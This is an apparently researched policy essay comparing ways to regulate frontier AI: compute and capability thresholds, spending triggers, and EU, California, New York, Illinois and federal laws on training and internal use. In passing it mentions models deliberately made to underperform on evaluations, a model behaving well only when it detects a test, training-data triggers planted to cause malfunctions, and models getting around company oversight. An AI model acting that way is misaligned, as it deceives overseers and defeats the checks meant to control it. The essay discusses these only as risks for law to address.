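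Providers can follow a code of practice or show that they comply in some other way. Heim and Koessler noted that mitigation and security duties go further than what a first filter like compute should strictly trigger. They wanted the code to base safeguards on test results rather than on compute alone.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office intends to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’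 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold fits it less well as those models improve. Heim and Koessler infer from the definition that the threshold should move with the leading models, and the Commission has the power to change it. At least three models had used more than 10^26 operations by May 2026, so a company whose model used 2 × 10^25 might reasonably argue that its model no longer matches the best.

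### Triggers based on capability

A law could attach duties to any model that can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help, rather than use training compute as a proxy for danger. The rule would still apply if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute. It would also exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless.

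The United States adopted a voluntary form of model regulation in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

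Capability triggers come too late for duties on training, and they are also hard to apply after training. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and a model may still have a dangerous capability that testers failed to elicit.

A more serious objection is that a capability trigger can reward a developer for not testing. A law might require expensive security for any model that tests have shown can help make a biological weapon. A developer that pays for thorough testing and finds the capability would then have to buy the security, while a rival that has an identical model but runs only easy tests would not. Heim and Koessler describe similar behaviour, with companies choosing convenient evaluations or deliberately making a model underperform.

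This objection is decisive against a law triggered only by what the developer has found, but legislators can write the trigger differently. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 based the trigger on the performance that "could reasonably be expected" from a model's training compute, so a developer could not have avoided regulation by not running tests. A government can also run the tests itself, although under Executive Order 14409 it depends on developers to offer their unreleased models.

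The EU's presumption largely reverses the incentive to avoid testing. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train is covered even if it knows nothing about the model's capabilities, and it needs evidence to be exempted. It also benefits if the model scores low on capability tests, which is a good reason for the Commission to have access to the model and run its own. Below the threshold, developers can still gain by not testing, because the Commission can designate only models it has reason to suspect.

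### The example developer

The example developer's training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would cross the EU threshold in the fourth of its twelve weeks. The developer would have to notify the Commission before then, because it would have known the total when it reserved the chips. It could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to argue that its model was well behind the best models while preparing to sell it in competition with them.

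Once the company sold access in Europe, all four Article 55 duties would clearly apply. It is less certain that they would apply during the three months of internal use, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company had a worldwide turnover of 3 billion euros, the largest fine would be 90 million euros. The start-up and the hospital would have no duties under these rules, although the rules on high-risk uses would still apply to the triage tool.

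A 10^26-operation rule would not cover the model, so under the 2023 executive order the company would have had nothing to report about the training run. Its 10,000 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 10^19 operations per second, would also have been well below the order's reporting threshold for clusters. But if the company had planned a successor with three times the compute, it would have had to report the plan before training started.

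The final version of SB 1047 would have excluded the model on both tests. The model used a little over a third of the compute threshold, and renting the chips for twelve weeks at $1.80 an hour each would cost about $36 million. The May 2024 draft would have covered it if training methods had become about 2.8 times as efficient since 2024.

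## The case for regulating developers

SB 1047 would not have covered the example developer, which spends $2 billion a year on AI research, because the bill's test was the size and cost of a single training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier rules should instead apply to any company that spends heavily on developing advanced AI. The rules could cover the company's training, testing, security and internal use, whether or not a particular model had crossed a threshold.

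### The proposal

The sample statute defines the research it covers to include any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding ordinary human reasoning across many kinds of task. It applies to any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, a new company with $3 billion to spend could come under the law in its first year, before it had trained anything.

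The $1 billion figure is an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or cover only companies that meet several tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that between five and ten American firms were producing frontier systems, so the law would apply to few companies.

They say much less about which duties the law should impose on developers, partly because they may disagree. At a minimum, the law might require a company to disclose how it handles its riskiest activities and to report when a dangerous capability has plausibly appeared. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

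### Why look at the company

Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government that stole an important training method could build powerful models without stealing the developer's weights. A badly vetted employee could sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. Managers could quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such theft or sabotage. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not address any of these dangers.

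Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Tests of each model alone could miss the danger of combining them. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them took much compute to train.

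These examples justify duties on the company more clearly than a spending trigger. A law can use a model's training compute to decide which developers it covers and still require them to vet their staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a law a sensible intermediate step. Their case for the spending trigger depends more on how quickly AI changes.

Models and training methods change every few months, while the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly. A legislator without technical training can follow which companies spend billions on AI much more easily than how those companies divide computing power between kinds of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. It would still need occasional updates, because a fixed sum will cover more firms as AI budgets grow.

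Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a report for every new model, a broad definition would produce paperwork for trivial changes, and a narrow one would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models. The company might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whatever it called the result.

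Lawyers could still argue over which decisions are "major". But if a company wrongly treated a change as minor, its next regular report would still have to disclose any major capability it had found, so the mistake would delay disclosure by months at most. Under a rule about new models, the same mistake could result in no report at all.

A high spending threshold also exempts small firms. A start-up with a budget of $50 million would not need to hire lawyers to find out whether the law applied, and a regulator with few technical experts could concentrate on a few companies. Compute thresholds have a similar effect at first, but that effect weakens as chips get cheaper.

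### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their model from finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as firms, with requirements that depend on characteristics such as size, but it approves drugs one at a time. They argue that this is partly because financial products change quickly, while drug development is slow and similar from year to year. They also point out that a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

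A model sold as a service resembles a bank's product in that the developer can change it at any time and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it. For instance, someone might plant text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when it encounters a particular phrase. If hundreds of millions of people and many businesses relied on that model, the flaw could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no unusual ability to do harm.

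The comparison fits downloadable models poorly. Nobody can recall the copies once a model is published, so they are more like pills that have left the factory, except that users can alter them. This is a reason to check the model before publication.

Neither drug regulation nor bank regulation is a pure example of one approach. Drug regulators inspect factories and collect reports of side effects, while banks must follow consumer protection rules about particular products. The 2008 financial crisis showed the danger of regulating only one kind of firm, because much of the risk had built up at companies such as Lehman Brothers that regulators did not supervise as ordinary banks.

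Bank supervisors can also measure a bank's capital, the owners' money available to absorb losses, and require a minimum amount. Nobody has a comparable number for the safety of an AI developer. The comparison with banking is a good argument for supervising developers continuously, but it gives little guidance on what to measure.

### Objections and replies

A company that spends far less than $1 billion might build a dangerous model. It could find a much cheaper training method, or general progress could make today's expensive capabilities cheap in a few years. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the risk of evasion, and admit that they have no very good answer. If only a few firms behind the frontier were dangerous, a separate law could cover them. If there were many, governments might consider restricting possession of powerful models, which would threaten personal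 liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have governments spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced models will bring risks that older ones do not. That is a good reply unless a small firm reaches the frontier, in which case the law would not cover one of the most capable models in the world.

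Companies might also evade the law by splitting up. The example developer could create five subsidiaries that each spent $400 million, none of them above the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields. Labour law can treat connected companies as one employer, and banking rules depend on who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempted split would be obvious.

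Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company uses the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, and the same engineers may work on research and on products. A developer that spent $1.1 billion on research could escape regulation by reporting a tenth of it as spending on serving customers. To challenge that, an auditor would need records of what the chips and engineers were doing. Relabelling is much less useful to a company that spends $5 billion, since it would have to disguise four-fifths of its research spending.

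A law that applies to a few firms might also entrench them. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion budget, so the burden is heaviest for the smallest covered company. A company spending $950 million would have a reason to stay below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold reduces the pressure towards concentration because start-ups are exempt, but this only helps companies far below the threshold, not a challenger about to cross it. Lighter duties for the smaller covered firms would reduce the problem.

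### California's two tiers

Several American laws now combine a test of the model with a test of the company. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" by a threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a $500 million revenue test to define a "large" one. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

Under California's law, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not retaliate against protected whistleblowers. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model it releases. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions.

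Only large developers must follow a published risk framework and send summaries of internal-use risk to the state. In their reports on new models, they must also include the results of their risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. According to CalMatters, they must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which an analysis for the California Legislature puts at up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue therefore has duties under the law but would not pay these fines for ignoring them.

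According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold in the company test from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for Ball and Ramakrishnan's purposes. A company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and use it internally for a year without selling anything. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, it would have only the lighter duties and would not have to assess the risks of internal use, whereas a threshold based on research spending would cover it fully.

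### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol and use appropriate safeguards against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

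The legislature had also passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The amended act is close to California's. It differs in combining incident reporting with a state oversight office, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026).

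Illinois kept the requirement for audits in its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and most of its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act goes further than the other two laws by making developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

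The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The audit is still useful because outsiders otherwise have only the developer's word that it kept its promises.

The lobbying over the Illinois law also bears on the worry about entrenchment. NYU Stern reports that technology companies lobbied fiercely against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Large developers might accept such rules because they already do much of what the law requires, because they think the risks are real, or because smaller rivals would find the rules harder to meet. Their position alone does not show which explanation is right.

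### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a federal law that comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Their June 2026 discussion draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, H.R. 9925, has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It separates the upper tiers mainly by research spending, and it counts a company's money together with that of its affiliates.

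| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
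| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The $1 billion in the table is a three-year total, or about $333 million a year, so the bill's large tier starts at a third of the annual spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. A company also needs some revenue to qualify, though only a modest amount, so a developer with none would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent.

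The top tier addresses the weakness in the Illinois audits. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, while the licensed organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. That will be very hard to apply, because it requires weighing, for example, faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of mass deaths.

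The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes it hard for companies to relabel their spending. Spending counts if it is attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns. Running finished models for customers is not on the list, so companies would still have a reason to classify shared costs as the cost of running models.

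The bill deals less carefully with splitting. It defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that the company owns directly. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers both direct and indirect control. The omission looks like a drafting slip, and Congress could correct it in a few words.

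A bigger limitation is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a new method made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring its developer under the law.

The bill's triggers also follow Ball and Ramakrishnan more closely than its duties do. The required framework applies to the company's frontier models and must cover the security of their weights. The requirement does not specifically mention the theft of training methods, one of the main reasons for looking beyond models. The emergency powers also apply to particular models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer was in the lowest tier. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made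 a new finding of danger.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law it means. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, criticises the restriction on states and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees, like any member of the public, could report safety incidents confidentially, but officials would not have to review those reports, and the official summary mentions no protection against retaliation.

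In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His request followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July.

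### The example developer

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, the example developer would have duties before training, during its three months of internal use and after release. The legislature could require it to vet staff with access to its systems, protect its training methods and report any dangerous capability it found. The start-up and the hospital would have no duties under this law.

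If the model had learned to perform well only when it detected a test, the company able to examine the training run could now have a duty to look for the problem. But the trigger does not guarantee such a duty. A law with the same trigger could require only a yearly report on governance, which might never lead anyone to examine the model.

The model is too small for SB 53 to apply, whatever the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the company either, even though the company would have spent $6 billion over 36 months.

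SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both apply once the company started training a successor with three times the compute, or about 1.08 × 10^26 operations. If its revenue had exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it would be a large developer under SB 53. It would also be in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, which requires a yearly audit, but its spending would be too low for the top tier. It could avoid both sets of duties by making the training run about 8% smaller, whereas it would have to halve its research budget to avoid a $1 billion spending trigger.

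## The case for regulating training and internal use

A spending trigger could bring the example developer under regulation before it had trained anything, but it doesn't settle what the company may do with a new model while only its staff can use it. People who want to regulate the development process focus on that period and the training run before it. As soon as a model exists, a thief can copy it, an employee can misuse it, and it can do damage on the company's own network. Its most consequential use may also be internal, in helping to build its successor. If a law's duties begin at release, the company may have half built that successor before anyone outside has examined the current model.

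These dangers call for different duties. Developers have to start protecting models against theft during training. They need access controls and logs to guard against misuse by staff. Automated AI research, in which models do the work that produces better models, is harder to regulate because a law on it has to restrict how a company does its own research.

### Approval before training

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests. American regulators approve aircraft designs and drugs this way. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the aviation process to AI models above a high compute threshold.

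The company would first apply for permission to train, describing the model, giving a timetable and estimating how the model's capabilities would develop. The regulator would verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. It would then monitor the training run, during which the two sides would agree on a list of requirements for deployment and an experiment to test each one. The company would run the experiments after training. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a card stating how the company could deploy the model and which precautions had to continue afterwards. The regulator could also recall a deployed model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024.

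Before permitting a developer to train a model, a regulator would mainly check the developer's security. It could not establish that the model was safe, because there would be no model to test yet. A trained model's weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who steals the file gets the model without paying to train it. *Certified Safe* cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not keep out a determined state.

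The historical examples support approval before sale better than approval before training. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an AI developer, unlike a drug company, can gain a great deal by using its own unapproved product. *Certified Safe* accordingly lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the main challenges for its scheme.

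*Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, remarkably few for more than ten million flights a year. The record is a little less reassuring when it includes two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people in 737 MAX aircraft certified by the Federal Aviation Administration.

It is also hard to decide what a model would have to demonstrate. Engineers know roughly what load a wing must bear, but nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a general-purpose model, or reliable experiments for everything it might include. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for better tests, agreed conditions for deployment and better ways to detect large-scale computing before a government adopts the scheme. The security checks could start sooner because they don't depend on solving the testing problem.

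### Three gaps in existing laws

A model used inside a company can have fewer restrictions and more access than the version offered to the public. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code and start training runs, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions.

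Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They identified three gaps:

- **Unclear scope.** The law leaves doubt about whether, or when, internal use triggers duties.
- **One-off compliance.** The company assesses a model at set points, although the model keeps changing between them.
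- **Information held only by the company.** The regulator can't find out for itself which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

All four had some version of each gap.

| Law or bill | Scope | Changes between assessments | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Arguably covers most internal use | Company reassesses after a "material" change, and judges what is material | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only once a model is on the market |
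| SB 53 | Covers "extensive" internal use but does not define it | Regular risk summaries; company decides which changes need disclosure | Summaries without the test data; no register of developers |
| RAISE Act | Similar wording, limited to models with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | Summaries without the test data; a register of large developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Covers developers broadly, but its ban applies only when a model leaves the company | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, but only on request |

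SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". But the statute does not define "extensively". Suppose 5,000 employees spend an hour a week drafting emails with a new model, while 20 researchers leave it running experiments day and night. The researchers' use is probably more dangerous, yet a company could plausibly call only the email drafting extensive.

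Kwon and Casper illustrate one-off compliance with a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March the model might be much more capable, but if the company classed each change as minor under its own criteria, it would have disclosed nothing. The next summary might be three months away, or longer if the company had set a different schedule.

An official may need to know a model's size and use to show that a law applies, but can demand those facts only once the law does apply. This circularity is less of an obstacle with the leading companies than Kwon and Casper suggest, because there are so few that an official could write to them all. It remains a problem with companies that nobody suspects, and even with a well-known company, the official may not know which models to ask about.

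Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without choosing between them. A law could impose duties based on what a model does, such as important work the company relies on, or on whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These are the right criteria, but applying them depends on the company's own description. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Companies could also keep continuous logs of changes for inspectors to examine.

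### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU Act does not mention internal use as plainly as SB 53 does. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would apply anyway:

- The company puts an AI system into service in the EU for its own use.
- It makes the system available on the EU market for business use, which could include its own business.
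- It is based in the EU, or has staff there, and uses the system, which makes it a deployer.
- It runs the system abroad, but people in the EU use the output.

These readings concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. The Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models apply when a company places those models on the market. Apollo Research connects systems to these duties through Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act. Under that passage, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Most internal uses need such a system, because a model alone can't open files or run code.

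The Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly, so that it might cover a model that simulates how a fruit fly moves but not one that helps a company develop its next product. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, so Apollo Research concludes that a training run alone does not make the Act apply.

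The Commission's FAQ covers internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and a developer could reasonably object that research on next year's model isn't essential to anything it sells today. Apollo Research would presumably reply that such research is still aimed at a product, but it accepts that the question remains open. Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way, though they draw on the same analysis, so their agreement adds little support. A legislature that wants to cover internal use would do better to say so in the statute.

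### AB 1 and evaluators inside companies

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026. One of them, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports both bills, says in the commentary *RTFB* that AB 1 would lower the model threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported that the bill would also cover more of the model development process.

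Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) proposes placing the strongest duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. This spending test would replace SB 53's revenue test, which largely exempts companies that have no products to sell.

All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. That would avoid much of the argument over "extensive" use, although someone would still have to decide at what point a researcher testing a partly trained model is using it. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the large companies, where they could notice daily changes that a quarterly summary might leave out. Kwon and Casper mention a precedent in nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site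 and see monitoring data in real time.

AB 1 would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, the deadline would be one hour, compared with 24 hours under SB 53. The state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

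### SB 27 and limits on research

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill, hope it will slow AI development and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their criticisms are useful, but they come mostly from people who want a stricter bill.

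The bill's main limits would apply only to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

Two restrictions would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's computing that it may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period after the company last changes a model's weights. During that period, the company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. It could still train the model further, evaluate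 it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

Because the waiting period runs from the last change to the weights, daily fine-tuning would keep restarting it. A company that wanted to use a model for research would have to freeze one version and wait. This rule deals well with models whose weights change between assessments, but giving the same model new tools would not restart the period.

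Lifland and colleagues think the two restrictions work well together. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more if AI came to do most of the research and new models arrived faster. If a company needs a year to produce each model, a two-month wait adds at most a sixth to the cycle. If automated research cut the year to one month, the same wait could triple the cycle. The real delay would be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep using older models.

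Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divided computing among safety, research and customers. The reports would include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, the emergency services office could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety, but only after making certain findings, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

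Supporters say no company can slow down on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies skip basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A limit on all the leading companies at once would reduce that pressure, though only among the companies it covered.

### What SB 27 leaves open

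Legislators have not yet set the bill's most important numbers, including the percentage for the research cap and the length of the waiting period. The maximum fine for each violation and each day is $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but that share is also blank. A research cap of 95% might change very little, while a cap of 20% could force companies to cancel training runs.

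Lifland and colleagues worry most about smaller models, because neither restriction applies to work with models trained on less than 10^25 operations, and training methods are improving quickly. A new model just below that threshold might already be better at research than the older, larger models that a company could use during a wait of several months. The company could then move its research to small models and lose little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would solve this problem but would also extend the rules to a great many minor experiments.

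Outsourcing is another way around the bill. A start-up could use a new model for AI research on the day it went on sale, while its developer was still waiting to do so, and the results might get back to the developer. Developers could also choose how to count operations on different kinds of chip, and would prefer the method that made their research share look smallest. Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports before then.

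The bill may also take effect too late to serve its purpose. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, a month after the restrictions would start. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a blunter measure, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as part of a package that also includes emergency shutdown plans.

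### Objections to limits on research

The most detailed early commentary on SB 27 came from its supporters, but opponents have good arguments to draw on. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known online as Roon liked AB 1 but was uneasy about capping the share of computing used for research.

A cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to research would favour companies with popular products. If a company with 100,000 chips used 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research, a 50% cap would not affect it. A company with the same number of chips that used 90,000 for research would have to take 40,000 of them off that work. The cap would also let any company do more research by buying more chips, as long as the rest of its computing grew too. A fixed limit on the amount of research computing would avoid both problems, but officials would have to revise it as chips and methods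 improved.

Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they supposedly restrain. He replies that the limits would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is right that a rival spending $900 million would escape SB 27's main limits. But a rival with few customers whose spending had just passed $1 billion would be worst off.

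The waiting period could also encourage early release. A company that can't use its new model for research can still sell it, so it loses money by keeping the model private for further tests. AB 1 would reduce this danger by requiring a risk assessment first, which is a good reason to pass the two bills together.

Another objection is that California would slow its own companies while foreign ones continued. Lifland and colleagues treat the bill as a stopgap. They hope it might gain a year for safety research and for federal and international agreements, though they call that quite optimistic. If those agreements never came, the objection would be much harder to answer. Congress might also overrule the state. According to Newsweek, a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on model development for three years.

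Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly drawn rules on internal use would burden legitimate experiments, and that companies have trade secrets to protect. Under SB 27, an emergency services office would review technical limits every quarter. It would need staff who understand AI research well enough to tell a dangerous acceleration from a normal year of good progress.

### Three months of internal use

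AB 1's lower threshold would cover the example developer's model, which is too small for SB 53. The company would have to assess the model before its staff began using it, and because its research budget is $2 billion, the state would also assign it an independent evaluator. If the model had learned to behave well only when it detected a test, the evaluator could at least ask about the training run.

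SB 27 seems to apply too, but the company could dispute it. According to Lifland and colleagues, only research spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion threshold. The training run accounts for only a small part of the company's $2 billion budget, so the company could fall below the threshold by attributing more than half of that budget to experiments with smaller models.

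Suppose the bill does apply, and legislators set the waiting period at two months. Staff could test the model and use it to look for security holes in the company's systems from the start of internal use, but they could not have it design a successor until the third month. If they fine-tuned the model in the sixth week, the waiting period would start again and run past the launch date, so the start-up could use the model for AI research before the company that built it could.

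The cap would cause problems immediately, because the company has no customers during those three months. If it owned only the 10,000 chips from the training run and the cap were 60%, it could use 6,000 for research and would have to use the other 4,000 for safety work or leave them idle.

Or it could train a second model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the bill's threshold. That would take the 10,000 chips about three weeks, and staff could start using the smaller model to work on the successor the day training finished.

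## The case for gathering information before choosing a target

To fill in the blanks in SB 27, California's legislators need to know how the leading companies divide their computing power and how much of their research AI already does, which only the companies can tell them. People who favor gathering information first argue that the same problem applies to every choice of target. In their view, a legislature that picks uses, models, developers or training today is guessing where serious harm will start, when it could find out before choosing.

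In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to have visibility into frontier AI development processes, models and applications, to help them decide which of these to regulate and how. The information would come through disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Their plan also included safety standards and ways to enforce them, and it did not propose waiting for the information first. Choosing a target only after gathering information goes further than their plan, and California came close to trying it between 2024 and 2026.

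### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues used the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty of governing AI systems before much scientific evidence about them exists. Part of the difficulty is secrecy. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they found "systemic opacity in key areas", even though many companies had published safety frameworks. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an early law may lock in rules that don't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm.

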